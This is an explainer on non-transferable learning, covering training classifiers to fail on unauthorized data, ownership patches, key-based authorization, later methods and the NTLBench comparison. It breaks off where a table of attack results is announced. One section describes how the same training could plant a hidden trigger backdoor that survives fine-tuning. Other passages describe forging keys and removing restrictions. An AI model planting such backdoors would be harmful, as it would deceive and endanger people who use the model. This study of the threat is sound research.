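# Non-transferable learning: training models to fail on unauthorized data

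## How does non-transferable learning make a model fail on chosen data?

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a machine learning model to work on one kind of data and fail on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) and gave a talk on it at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations. NTL reverses the usual aim of research on moving models between kinds of data, which is to keep the model working after the move.

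Non-transferable learning was designed to address the theft and misuse of expensive models. Training a good classifier takes a carefully designed network, a large labelled dataset, long runs on specialist hardware and expert tuning, but the resulting model is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy. Owners could already encrypt those numbers so that only people with a secret key could run the model. But encryption doesn't limit what data those people use it on, and models often work on data they weren't trained for. One of the ordinary classifiers in the paper was trained to read handwritten digits laid over varied backgrounds, and it then read plain handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy. An owner who licenses that model for the first task also gives the licensee a model that can do the second. The paper gives the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on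 adults' data and wants it to be useless for teenagers.

In this literature, a *domain* is a body of data with its own distribution. Scanned envelopes and photographs of house numbers are different domains, even though both show the digits 0 to 9. The model must keep working on the authorized data, called the *source domain*, and should fail on the unauthorized data, called the *target domain*. Both domains use the same labels, so a scanned 7 and a photographed 7 should both be labeled 7. If the scans are the authorized data, an NTL model should classify only the scanned 7 correctly.

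The network has two parts. The *feature extractor*, Φ, turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The *classifier*, Ω, turns the features into a probability for each class. Anyone who has the model file can train it further on new data, which is called *fine-tuning* and usually takes far less computation than training from scratch. The split matters because a thief may need to retrain only the classifier.

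NTL has two settings, which differ in what the owner knows about the target. In *target-specified* NTL, the owner knows the target and has labelled pictures from it. In *source-only* NTL, the owner has no target pictures and the model should fail on everything outside the source, so the method generates stand-in pictures from the source data. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey of the field, still sorts methods this way. Both settings need training data that represents what the model should fail on, called the *auxiliary domain*. In target-specified NTL, this is the target domain.

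### The objective, term by term

Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, each meant to lower a single number, the loss. NTL computes this loss from three measurements: the classification loss on source pictures (L_S), the same loss on auxiliary pictures (L_A), and a distance between the features of the two domains.

Wang and colleagues write both classification losses as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The measure is not symmetric, so its direction matters, and the direction in their formula (prediction against label) cannot be what the computer worked out. A label puts all its probability on one class and zero on the rest. The printed formula divides by those zeros, and comes out infinite as soon as the model leaves any probability on a wrong class. The authors trained in PyTorch, a standard software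 library, and the built-in loss, PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, runs the other way, label against prediction. For a single right answer that reduces to −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. This is the ordinary classification loss, and presumably the one they used. (There is a wrinkle. By default PyTorch averages over every class as well as every picture, which makes the loss of a ten-class model ten times smaller than the true divergence. The numbers below assume the true value.)

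The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two sets of samples through pairwise similarities. The similarity of two feature lists z and z′ is exp(−‖z − z′‖²), close to 1 when they nearly match and close to 0 when they lie far apart. Then:

MMD = (average similarity within the source) − 2 × (average similarity across domains) + (average similarity within the auxiliary domain)

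If the two sets of features coincide, the terms cancel and MMD is 0. If each set forms a tight clump and the clumps lie far apart, MMD approaches its maximum, 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The paper uses five such similarity functions of different widths, and if their values are summed, the maximum is 10.

The objective combines the three measurements:

L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

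Here α and α′ are scaling factors, both 0.1 in the experiments, and β and β′ are caps, both 1.

As a made-up example, suppose a batch partway through training gives L_S = 0.05, L_A = 6 and MMD = 5. The model gives the true class about 95% probability on a typical source picture and about 0.25% on a typical target picture. L_dis is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the product α · L_A · L_dis is 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Both are under their caps, so L = 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25.

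The update now moves the parameters in the direction that lowers L fastest. At this point, raising L_S by one unit would raise L by 1, while raising L_A by one unit would lower L by 0.05 and raising MMD by one unit would lower it by 0.06. A change in the source loss therefore affects L about twenty times as much as an equal change in the target loss. Suppose the step leaves L_S unchanged and raises L_A to 7 and MMD to 5.5. Then L_dis is 0.55, the product is 0.385, and L falls to −0.335.

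Non-transferable learning multiplies L_A by L_dis instead of adding them. When the features of the two domains coincide, MMD is 0, the whole second term is 0, and L equals L_S whatever the value of L_A. Errors on the target therefore reduce the loss only when the features differ. Training can still start because two batches of different pictures never have exactly the same features. Likewise, pulling the features apart doesn't reduce the loss while the model still gets the target pictures right.

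The cap β is needed because −log p has no upper limit. Without it, training could keep lowering L indefinitely by making wrong answers on the target more confident, even if accuracy on the source fell. With L_dis at 0.5, raising L_A from 20 to 40 would lower L by 1. That would offset a rise in L_S from 0.05 to nearly 1.05, which means a fall in the probability of the right answer on source pictures from 95% to about 35%. With the cap, the second term stops at 1. In this example it stops once L_A reaches 20, when the true class has a probability of about two in a billion, and from then on only L_S affects the updates. The inner cap, β′, does less. If MMD cannot exceed 10, then α′ · MMD cannot exceed 1, and at the standard setting β′ never takes effect.

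### The information argument and its gaps

Wang and colleagues justify the formula with the *information bottleneck*, a theory of what good features should contain. It uses *mutual information*, I(a; b), the number of bits you learn about b from knowing a. For example, features that reveal which of ten equally common digits a picture shows carry log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits about the label, and features that reveal which of two equally large domains it came from carry 1 bit about the domain.

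In this theory good features z keep everything about the label y and nothing about a *nuisance* n, meaning something that changes how the picture looks without changing the right answer. The domain is such a nuisance. Ordinary training across domains tries to bring I(z; n) down to zero, and NTL tries to raise it. Proposition 1 in the paper, with x for the picture, puts a limit on it:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

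The label y and the domain n affect the features z only through the picture x, so the features cannot hold more information about the pair (y, n) than about x, and I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n). The chain rule for mutual information splits I(z; y, n) into I(z; n) + I(z; y | n). The authors conclude that training should reduce the last term, the information the features hold about the label within a domain. They reduce it only on the auxiliary domain, by raising L_A.

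The proposition is correct, but it only raises an upper bound on I(z; n), which need not rise with it. The bound also seems to be far above any value I(z; n) can reach, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. Training uses 8,000 source pictures and 8,000 auxiliary ones. If every picture gets its own distinct features, I(z; x) is log₂ 16,000, or about 14 bits. Subtracting the information about the label removes at most 3.3 bits, so the bound is more than 10 bits, while I(z; n) can never exceed 1.

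The paper recognizes part of this difficulty, noting that raising L_A alone might change only the classifier and leave the features of the two domains alike, so that a few labelled target pictures would be enough to fine-tune the classifier back. The MMD term is there for this reason. Theorem 2 states that when MMD "increases to saturation", I(z; n) increases too. Its proof assumes that the features of each domain lie symmetrically around one centre, which is doubtful for a ten-class model, whose features tend to form a cluster per class. The paper's empirical check is more convincing. Separate classifiers were trained to tell the two domains apart from the features alone, and I(z; n), estimated from their results, rose as the model trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

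One can reach the same design without information theory. The classifier receives nothing but features. If a source 7 and a target 7 have the same features, they get the same answer, and no amount of training will make one right and the other wrong. Separate features make different answers possible, and L_A then makes the target answers wrong. (Separation does no harm by itself. A model's features can reveal the domain perfectly while its answers are right on both.)

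The argument fails at Theorem 1, which states that as the classification loss rises, I(z; y), the information the model's features contain about the label, falls. A ten-class model that always answers "true label plus one", with 9 wrapping round to 0, is a counterexample. The paper does not include this example or the analysis that follows. The model is always wrong, and its loss can be arbitrarily high because the loss grows with its confidence in the wrong answers. Yet subtracting one from its answer, with 0 wrapping round to 9, gives the true label, so its answers carry 3.32 bits about the label, as many as a perfect model's. A model that calls every picture a 3 can also have a high loss, but it is right 10% of the time and its answers carry no information about the label.

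A later method called DSO, covered in the survey by Hong and colleagues, trains models on exactly the "plus one" rule in this example.

The proof wrongly treats answers that rarely match the label as answers that contain no information about it. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, lower accuracy means less information only until accuracy reaches chance, which is 10% here. A model needs information about the right answer to score below chance. The proof also assumes a chain from features to answer to label, which would mean that the features contain no more information about the label than the answers do. In fact, the label shapes the picture, the picture determines the features, and the features determine the answer. Information can be lost at each stage, so the features contain at least as much information about the label as the answers do, and may well contain more.

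Real NTL models resemble the one that calls everything a 3. Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) found in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* that trained NTL models put all the target pictures into one class with very high confidence, so relabelling the answers recovers nothing. But the features behind the answers may still separate the pictures by class. MMD pushes the target features together somewhat, since it rises when they resemble each other, but tightly clustered features can still be arranged by class, and no term in the objective measures how much information the features hold about the label.

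How easily the lost ability might return depends on how the model fails. A "plus one" model regains it as soon as somebody reorders its ten outputs, without any training. A one-class model with orderly features might need a new classifier and a few labelled pictures. A thief must rebuild the features only if they no longer distinguish the classes. An owner cannot tell from a high L_A which of these models they have, and the theory gives no reason to assume the last case, which is the most favourable to the owner.

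### Accuracy when the target is known

Wang and colleagues tested target-specified NTL on five sets of digit pictures. MNIST has handwritten digits, USPS has digits scanned from envelopes, and SVHN has house numbers from Google Street View. MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and SYN-D has synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds. They used every possible pair of sets as source and target. Their network was VGG-11, a standard image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained it on 8,000 pictures each from the source and target, tested it on 1,000 others per dataset, and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

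Each column in the table is a source and each row is a test set. Each cell gives the percent accuracy after ordinary training on the source, followed by the accuracy after NTL. The diagonal shows results on the source itself.

| Tested on | Source: MNIST | Source: USPS | Source: SVHN | Source: MNIST-M | Source: SYN-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 → 97.9 | 84.7 → 8.6 | 52.0 → 9.5 | 97.0 → 11.7 | 60.4 → 10.7 |
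| USPS | 86.4 → 14.5 | 99.8 → 98.8 | 69.0 → 14.2 | 80.0 → 13.7 | 74.6 → 6.8 |
| SVHN | 33.3 → 13.1 | 26.8 → 8.6 | 89.5 → 88.4 | 47.8 → 19.1 | 37.8 → 8.3 |
| MNIST-M | 57.4 → 9.8 | 31.5 → 9.8 | 34.7 → 10.2 | 91.3 → 89.2 | 35.0 → 12.5 |
| SYN-D | 35.7 → 8.9 | 37.5 → 8.8 | 55.1 → 11.6 | 45.5 → 10.2 | 97.2 → 96.1 |

The method works as intended. The largest drop is in the example from the start of this section, where the model trained on MNIST-M falls from 97.0% to 11.7% accuracy on MNIST. Blind guessing among ten classes gives 10%, and most of the target accuracies are within a few points of that. Accuracy on the source data falls by between 1 and about 2%. The scatter around 10% also fits the finding that these models give the same answer for every target picture, because the accuracy of such a model equals that class's share of the test set.

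Wang and colleagues report an average drop of about 80% in target accuracy, measured relative to the starting accuracy rather than in percentage points. With MNIST as the source, mean accuracy on the four targets falls from 53.2% to 11.6%, which is 41.6 points, or 78% of the starting value. A fall to chance would have been 81%, so almost all of the above-chance accuracy was gone. But the relative figure hides that the starting accuracy was sometimes low. An ordinary MNIST model already misreads two house numbers out of three, and lowering its accuracy from 33.3% to 13.1% protects much less than lowering the MNIST-M model's from 97.0% to 11.7%.

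The pattern holds on pictures of objects. The experiments on CIFAR10 and STL10, two sets of small photographs with ten classes each, used the slightly deeper VGG-13. With STL10 as source and CIFAR10 as target, the NTL model scored 85.4% on the source and 9.4% on the target. The VisDA experiments used that dataset's training and validation sets as the two domains and tested two larger networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. VisDA has 12 object categories, so chance is about 8%. On VGG-19, ordinary training gave 93.4% on the source and 45.2% on the target, and NTL gave 92.8% and 8.9%.

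With STL10 as the source and CIFAR10 as the target, target accuracy stayed between 8.7% and 12.2% as the scaling factors α and α′ were varied in turn from 0.01 to 0.5. Source accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 88.0% and was highest at the smallest α. Some of that spread may be noise. Still, on this pair a low setting was enough to bring target accuracy down to chance, and higher settings mostly reduced accuracy on the owner's data.

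## How can a model owner use it, and how well did that work?

Wang and colleagues proposed two uses, both of which start with the owner adding a fixed pattern, the *patch*, to every picture in a dataset. This creates an artificial domain that differs from the original only in the pattern. The owner can then use NTL to make the model fail on patched pictures, so that the patch serves as the owner's signature, or on unpatched pictures, so that it serves as a key.

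### The patch as a signature

*Ownership verification* means showing who owns a model by a behaviour that only the owner's training would have produced. The owner patches a picture by adding a value v to the red channel of every pixel whose row or column number is even (three quarters of the picture), with the result capped at 255. Wang and colleagues set v to 20 for MNIST, USPS and SVHN, to 80 for MNIST-M, SYN-D, CIFAR10 and STL10, and to 100 for VisDA, because busier pictures needed a stronger patch to make patched and unpatched pictures distinguishable. They describe the patch as shallow and light, which fits a v of 20 better than one of 80, since 80 is almost a third of the channel's range.

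The owner trains the model with target-specified NTL, using the ordinary pictures as the source domain and the patched copies as the auxiliary domain. To check a suspect model, they run the same test pictures through it with and without the patch and compare the accuracies. The check requires only the model's answers, so it also works on a model behind an online service.

An ordinary MNIST model scored 99.5% both with and without the patch, while the NTL model scored 10.2% with it and 98.9% without. On CIFAR10, the ordinary model scored 81.7% with the patch and 89.2% without, and the NTL model scored 14.8% with it and 88.9% without. The patch can also hurt ordinary models a little (the ordinary SYN-D model lost 9.4 points), so a drop in accuracy proves nothing by itself. But the NTL models' drops are much larger. Out of 20 patched CIFAR10 pictures, an ordinary model would get about 16 right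 and the NTL model about 3.

Owners could already use *watermarks* for this purpose. These are hidden marks in a model's weights, or odd answers that the model learns to give to special inputs. But a thief can often remove them by training the model a little more. Wang and colleagues argued that their signature would last longer because it depends on features of the patched pictures that have little to do with the main task. They tested it against six removal methods.

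Four of these were forms of fine-tuning that ran for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with 30% of the original training set. One updated the whole network. Another first replaced the classifier with a random one, and a third adjusted the learning rate using an estimate of how much each weight matters. The last added an equal number of unlabelled pictures from similar domains and used the stolen model to label them. The authors also tried writing a new watermark over the old one by putting a small white square in the corner of one training picture in fifteen. Finally, they tried *pruning*, which here meant deleting 70% of the weights.

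All six removal attempts failed, with accuracy on patched pictures staying between 9.1% and 16.3% across eight datasets. Most of the attempts changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1.3 points, but pruning reduced the SVHN model's accuracy on them from 89.0% to 56.7%.

How much this proves depends on what the thief knows. None of the removers had labelled pictures from the domain they were trying to recover, which here means patched pictures with correct labels. For a secret signature that is a fair test, because a thief who doesn't know the patch cannot make such pictures. For natural domains it is not. Someone who steals an MNIST-M model in order to read plain MNIST digits probably has some labelled MNIST digits. The test with the random classifier might seem to settle whether an NTL model's features still separate the classes on the target, but the new classifier trained only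 on unpatched pictures and never had a chance to learn the patched ones. (Source data can be enough for a better attack. Hong and colleagues describe a later one that undid NTL with less than 10% of it.)

The patch also stops being secret the first time an owner demonstrates it in public. After that, anyone with labelled pictures can add the patch to them and fine-tune the model on them. All six removal methods changed the model. The operator of a stolen model could instead blur or compress each incoming picture before classifying it, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the signature survives that.

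Someone could also falsely claim to own a model. *MeMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for another type of neural network, shows that a dishonest claimant who can inspect a published model can choose a key that already matches it. A similar attack looks possible against NTL. Researchers have known for years how to compute a single faint pattern that makes an ordinary classifier fail on most pictures, and a claimant could present such a pattern as their "patch" for a model they never trained. To counter this, *MeMark* requires a key that the claimant committed to earlier. An NTL owner could do the same by depositing the patch with a third party before releasing the model.

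### Restricting a model without target data

A signature helps an owner only after a theft. To prevent misuse, the owner needs source-only NTL, which uses stand-in images for unauthorized data. These images must differ from the source data but still show recognizable digits or objects.

Wang and colleagues made them with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The *generator* turns random noise and a requested label into a picture. The *discriminator* tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, and in this version it also predicts the label. They trained the pair until the generated pictures resembled the source, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator further on a new loss:

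L_aug = −min(d, MMD) + label loss

The MMD here compares the discriminator's features for real and generated pictures. Lowering the loss pushes the generated pictures away from the source until the MMD reaches d, after which more distance doesn't reduce the loss. The label loss stays low only while the discriminator still classifies the pictures as the requested class. Without the label loss, the generator could reach any distance by producing meaningless pictures, and training a model to fail on those wouldn't help the owner.

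The paper uses five values of d, from 0.1 to 0.5. Training might take the steepest route every time, which would make all the generated sets differ from the source in the same way. To get four different directions, the paper freezes a growing share of the generator's layers, starting with the first quarter. Five distances in four directions give twenty sets of stand-in pictures, which NTL uses as the auxiliary domain.

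The five digit datasets give twenty pairs of a source and an unseen target, and accuracy on the target fell below 15% in sixteen of them. For the model trained on MNIST-M, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.0% to 14.7%, close to the 11.7% it reached when the target was known. Accuracy on the source fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The poor result was for the model trained on SYN-D's noisy synthetic digits. Its accuracy on MNIST fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%, whereas it fell to 10.7% when the target was known. The paper does not explain this. MNIST's plain digits may lie further from SYN-D than any of the generated sets do, since a d of 0.5 is small on a scale that runs to at least 2. Or the generator may never have shifted its images toward plain digits.

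Source-only NTL was also more sensitive to its settings than NTL with a known target. On VisDA, accuracy outside the source ranged from 14.4% to 32.5% across different values of the scaling factors α and α′, compared with 8.7% to 11.3% when the target was known. This sensitivity is a problem because an owner without target pictures can't measure target accuracy, and so can't tell which settings work well.

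### The patch as a key

*Applicability authorization* means limiting the data on which a model works, whoever is using it. To build it, Wang and colleagues used the owner's pictures with the patch added as the source domain. The auxiliary domain contained the same pictures without the patch, plus the generated pictures with and without it. The model should therefore work only on pictures that are like the owner's and have the patch.

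The table shows percent accuracy on the digit datasets. "Mean elsewhere" is the average over the nine unauthorized combinations, which are the model's own dataset without the patch and the four other datasets with and without it.

| Model's source | Own pictures, patched | Own pictures, no patch | Highest on another dataset, patched | Mean elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 | 11.6 | 17.7 (SVHN) | 13.0 |
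| USPS | 98.9 | 6.6 | 10.4 (SYN-D) | 9.1 |
| SVHN | 88.9 | 9.2 | 12.9 (MNIST-M) | 10.6 |
| MNIST-M | 90.6 | 25.6 | 42.7 (MNIST) | 19.2 |
| SYN-D | 95.8 | 33.7 | 19.2 (MNIST-M) | 13.6 |

The first three models behave as intended, but the other two keep some accuracy on unauthorized data. The SYN-D model classifies a third of its own pictures correctly without a key, and the MNIST-M model scores 42.7% on patched MNIST. That score is more than four times the rate of blind guessing, though Wang and colleagues think it is low enough to discourage users, and it probably would discourage a paying customer. An owner might worry about exactly this case, in which a licensee with a valid key tries the MNIST-M model on plain digits. Results are similar for photographs. The CIFAR10 model scores 85.9% on its own patched pictures and 11.5% without the patch, but 42.3% on patched STL10.

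Wang and colleagues present the restriction on data as a safeguard against stolen keys. Unlike the key to an encrypted model, a stolen patch lets a thief use an NTL model only on the kind of data it was trained for. This is a real advantage, though the leaks in the table limit it. But the patch is the only barrier for that kind of data, and anyone who learns it can apply it. Wang and colleagues say they did not focus on making the patch unique or hard to forge, and leave both for later work.

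As it stands, the patch looks easy to forge. Subtracting a picture from its patched version reveals the grid, except where the red channel was already near its maximum. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a model whose key was a fixed square of three by three pixels. With 500 intercepted pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same picture with and without the key, the attacker forged the key every time. The patch of Wang and colleagues covers the whole picture, but it is also a fixed addition, and I see no reason to expect it to be harder to forge.

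An attacker who has the model file may not need intercepted pictures. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, locked a CIFAR-10 classifier to a small pattern derived from the manufacturing quirks of one chip. The model scored 94.13% with the pattern and 6.02% without it. They then simulated an attacker who knew that a lock existed but did not have the chip. By adjusting a pattern of their own until the model classified labelled pictures correctly, the attacker recovered more than 90% accuracy. The attacker's pattern can have the same effect as the real key without matching it. Wang and colleagues did not test their patch against such a search.

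Yang and colleagues found a defence that adds random noise to the training pictures and has the model take a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input. The attacker's pattern then gave the attacker no benefit, but accuracy for the authorized user fell to 78.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it fell from 53.03% to 18.52%, which makes the model nearly useless to the authorized user too.

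*LymphNode* instead leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small component that disrupts the model's internal features unless the picture carries a hidden 32-bit code. An owner can set it up with 50 to 100 pictures and no retraining, and the forgery attacks that always succeeded against the fixed square never succeeded against the code. However, Pei and colleagues assume that the model runs in an environment the attacker can't tamper with. Someone who can edit the model could find the component and bypass it. An NTL restriction is part of the weights, so any copy of the file includes it. Encrypting the weights also protects a stolen file, but Pei and colleagues consider decrypting them for every query too slow for small devices.

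Methods that prevent unauthorized use of a model remain less common than methods that verify ownership afterwards. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed protections for models that generate images and video in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, and judged the preventive methods much less developed.

### The same training as a backdoor

The ownership patch is a *backdoor*, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious trainer could use NTL to plant one and then release the model publicly. The model would pass ordinary tests but fail whenever somebody added the trigger pattern to a picture. That could be dangerous in a model that reads road signs or checks faces.

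Six methods failed to erase the owner's signature from a model, which is good for an honest owner but bad for a user who downloads a model from a stranger. The results suggest that if the downloaded model had a backdoor, fine-tuning it on clean pictures would not remove it.

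## What did later methods change, and do their restrictions hold?

The original NTL requires source data, labelled target pictures or generated stand-ins, and a full training run, and it slightly lowers accuracy on the source. Each later method removes one of these requirements or reduces the accuracy loss. The later methods did less to protect the restriction from attackers. On one standard test, researchers have since recovered most of the blocked accuracy for four of five methods without target pictures.

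### Asking less of the owner

In *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, Zeng and Lu (2022) moved from images to text and removed the need for target labels, which are expensive. Their method, UNTL, builds on BERT, a language model that turns a passage into a list of features. They tested it on MultiNLI, a task in which a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from several genres, such as travel guides and government documents, and each genre served as a domain.

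Without target labels, UNTL cannot have a term that rewards wrong answers. Its loss is

L = L_CE + β · L_DC − λ · min(c, MMD)

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the source, c is a cap, and β and λ are weights. L_DC is the loss of a small extra classifier that predicts the domain from the features. Lowering L_DC makes the domain easier to predict from the features, which separates the two sets more clearly than MMD does alone.

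This formula has no term that rewards errors on the target, but training with it still produces them. An ordinarily trained model that learned from travel guides scored 80.4% on government text, and UNTL reduced that to 34.6%, where chance is 33.3%. Over all pairs of genres, target accuracy ended between 32.6% and 40.0%, about as low as with labels, while source accuracy fell by about one point on average. This is probably because the classifier trains only on source features, so its predictions mean little when the target features lie elsewhere. Zeng and Lu observed that the classifier tends to give every target text the same label, and they point out that such a model would look accurate on a target where most examples have that label.

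Their theoretical argument uses a known bound from research on domain adaptation:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · (divergence between the domains) + constant

Training increases the divergence, which raises the upper bound on target error. As with Proposition 1 of the original paper, a higher bound doesn't guarantee higher error, so the evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

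UNTL can also come with a key that unlocks the target, whereas the patch in the original paper unlocked the owner's own kind of data. Zeng and Lu intended the key for a service with regular users and members, which would otherwise have to run two models. One version of the key is a fixed sentence in front of the input, the deliberately ungrammatical "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others". Training moves target text closer to the source in feature space when the sentence is present and farther away when it is absent. The other version is an adapter, an extra module of 99,000 parameters that makes target inputs resemble source inputs. Average target accuracy was about 36% without a key, 69.7% with the sentence and 74.4% with the adapter, which is close to an ordinary model's accuracy. The sentence also lowered members' accuracy on the source by about 5%, while the adapter did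 not lower it.

Some owners have a trained model but no access to its training data, perhaps because the data are private. For this case, *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) deletes some of the model's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Peng, Qu and colleagues hypothesize that a trained network contains weights that matter for the target but hardly at all for the source, so deleting them removes the model's ability on the target and preserves its ability on the source. MAP learns a mask of ones and zeros that determines which weights to delete.

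To preserve the model's ability on the source domain without source data, MAP trains generators to produce pictures that the original model classifies with confidence. The masked copy is trained to match the original's predictions on these pictures and to depart from them on real target pictures, which the original model also labels. Another version generates the target pictures too, so it needs no real data. Peng and colleagues argue that this approach suits model owners, who rarely know every forbidden domain at the outset and, with earlier methods, typically have to start again from scratch.

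Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning*, keep the trained network's weights fixed and train only small classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. The network classifies source pictures at a late exit, using features that describe objects, and target pictures at an early exit, using features that carry little information about what the picture shows. This also eases a conflict in the original design, which trains one set of weights both to recognize a 7 in source pictures and to fail on it in target pictures. In one test, the exits had 7.75 million parameters to train, compared with 85.81 million for the earlier methods.

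This saving may weaken the restriction. If the main network is unchanged, it can still extract everything it could before from a target picture, and anyone with the model file can remove the restriction by replacing the exits. MAP does delete some of the model's ability, though nobody knows how hard that ability is to relearn. According to the survey by Hong and colleagues, the papers that introduced UNTL and MAP did not test either method against an attacker who retrains the model.

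### Drawing the boundary closer to the source

Other researchers kept NTL's original requirements but tried to restrict models more precisely. MMD compares two sets as wholes, so a few target pictures can stay close to the source while the average distance grows. *Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with CUTI-domain, which builds an artificial domain between the source and the target and trains the model to fail there too.

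The artificial domain combines the source's style with the target's content. Inside an image network, features come in channels, and the mean and spread of each channel capture much of a picture's style, including its texture, brightness and background. CUTI-domain multiplies a target picture's features by a learned function of the spread of a source picture's channels, then adds a learned function of their mean. The result keeps the target's objects but looks more like the source. Throughout training, the model learns to succeed on the source, while alternating between learning to fail on the artificial domain in one pass through the data and on the real target in the next.

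Both domains show the same kinds of object, so a perfect mixture would be indistinguishable from source data, and no model could fail on one and succeed on the other. The method presumably works because the mixture is imperfect and the model learns to rely on the small differences that remain. This reliance matters when someone attacks the model.

On four digit datasets, CUTI-domain lowered target accuracy by an average of 55.9 points, against 46.5 for NTL. This overstates CUTI-domain's advantage, because the NTL figure comes from the original paper, where the ordinary models had lower target accuracy to begin with. (The ordinary MNIST model classified USPS digits with 98.0% accuracy in the new experiments and 86.4% in the old ones.) Both methods also end near chance, where a difference of a few points means little. The gains on other datasets are more convincing. With CIFAR10 as source and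 STL10 as target, CUTI-domain kept 83.9% accuracy on the source, while NTL kept 78.2%. When the target was unknown during training, CUTI-domain lowered accuracy on STL10 to 14.0%, and NTL only to 35.8%.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, worried instead about what a restricted model learns. In their example, a wildlife park trains a model to recognize its camels and sheep and wants the model to be useless to a zoo. In the wild, camels stand in desert and sheep on grassland. A model can satisfy the NTL objective by associating desert with camels and ignoring the animals whenever the background is a zoo. It will then misclassify a camel on grass, and its failure in zoos may depend on incidental details of the training pictures.

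Their method, H-NTL, first separates content from style. Two encoders each compress a picture into a short list of numbers. They are trained so that one list predicts the label, the other predicts the domain, and a decoder can rebuild the picture from both. The final model then learns to classify source pictures by content and target pictures by style, so it classifies a zoo camel by its enclosure. This works only if style is a poor predictor of the label on target pictures. If the zoo kept its camels on sand and its sheep on grass, the model could still tell them apart by their enclosures.

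H-NTL also trains the model toward a particular wrong answer, whereas NTL trains it away from the right one. In their survey, Hong and colleagues report that training toward a wrong answer always converges better, and the gradients show why it should. Let p be the probability the model gives to the true class. Raising the loss −log p lowers the network's score for that class, with a gradient of size 1 − p. The gradient is only 0.05 while the model is still right, with p at 0.95, but rises to 0.9975 once the model is badly wrong, with p at 0.0025. NTL needs a cap because this gradient never shrinks as the model gets worse. Now let q be the probability of a chosen wrong answer. Lowering −log q raises that answer's score, with a gradient of size 1 − q, which is large at first and shrinks as q approaches 1. This loss also can't fall below zero, so training has a point at which to stop.

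Even with better convergence, a designer still has to choose which wrong answers the model should give. DSO's "plus one" answers are easy to undo by subtracting one, whereas H-NTL's answers come from the style of the picture and have no such simple inverse.

### Five methods on nine datasets

Until 2025 each group had tested its own method with its own settings. Hong and colleagues then built NTLBench, which runs five methods under the same conditions on nine datasets and tests them against 15 attacks. The methods are NTL, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL, and SOPHON, which is designed to resist fine-tuning on labelled target data. All use the same network, VGG-13, on 64-by-64-pixel images. For each method the benchmark tries five values around the original settings and keeps the best. The lead author also led the work on H-NTL and on the strongest of the attacks, so the comparison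 is not fully independent, though Hong and colleagues criticize H-NTL too.

The table gives percent accuracy on the source and then on the target, before any attack.

| Method | CIFAR & STL | Office-Home | DomainNet | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2 / 65.7 | 66.4 / 36.9 | 45.6 / 9.9 | 83.0 / 43.0 |
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 76.3 / 14.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 76.9 / 12.2 |
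| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 79.0 / 15.3 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 45.9 / 17.6 | 30.1 / 2.5 | 74.4 / 18.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 69.6 / 10.4 |

On small photographs with ten classes, most of the methods work as their inventors promised. On harder data, they either lose accuracy on the authorized (source) data or fail to restrict accuracy on the unauthorized (target) data. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object, NTL keeps its source accuracy but lowers target accuracy only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, which has 345 categories in styles from photographs to sketches, NTL's source accuracy falls from 45.6% to 7.6%, and CUPI-domain produces a model that recognizes almost nothing on either source or target data.

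NTLBench scores a method by averaging its source accuracy with its error rate on the target, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 50. On DomainNet, an ordinary model scores about 68 and the best restricted one, H-NTL, about 66, so by this measure an owner does better without a restriction. This is partly because the ordinary model was already wrong on 90% of the target, so a restriction could raise the score only slightly but could lower it a lot.

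On VLCS, another of the nine, H-NTL lowers target accuracy only from 56.9% to 42.7%, and no other method gets it below 26%. VLCS has five classes, some much larger than others, so a model that predicts the same class for every input can still score well above 20%. Zeng and Lu had warned about this case, in which accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model has retained.

### What attackers recover without target labels

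NTLBench tests its attacks on the CIFAR and STL pair, where the restrictions looked strongest. Each attacker has the model file and a tenth as much data as the owner trained on. The table shows target accuracy for attackers who lack target labels. Source fine-tuning includes four ordinary variants, which retrain the whole network or only its last layer, with or without resetting that layer first. The source fine-tuning column and the last column show the highest accuracy that any variant reached.

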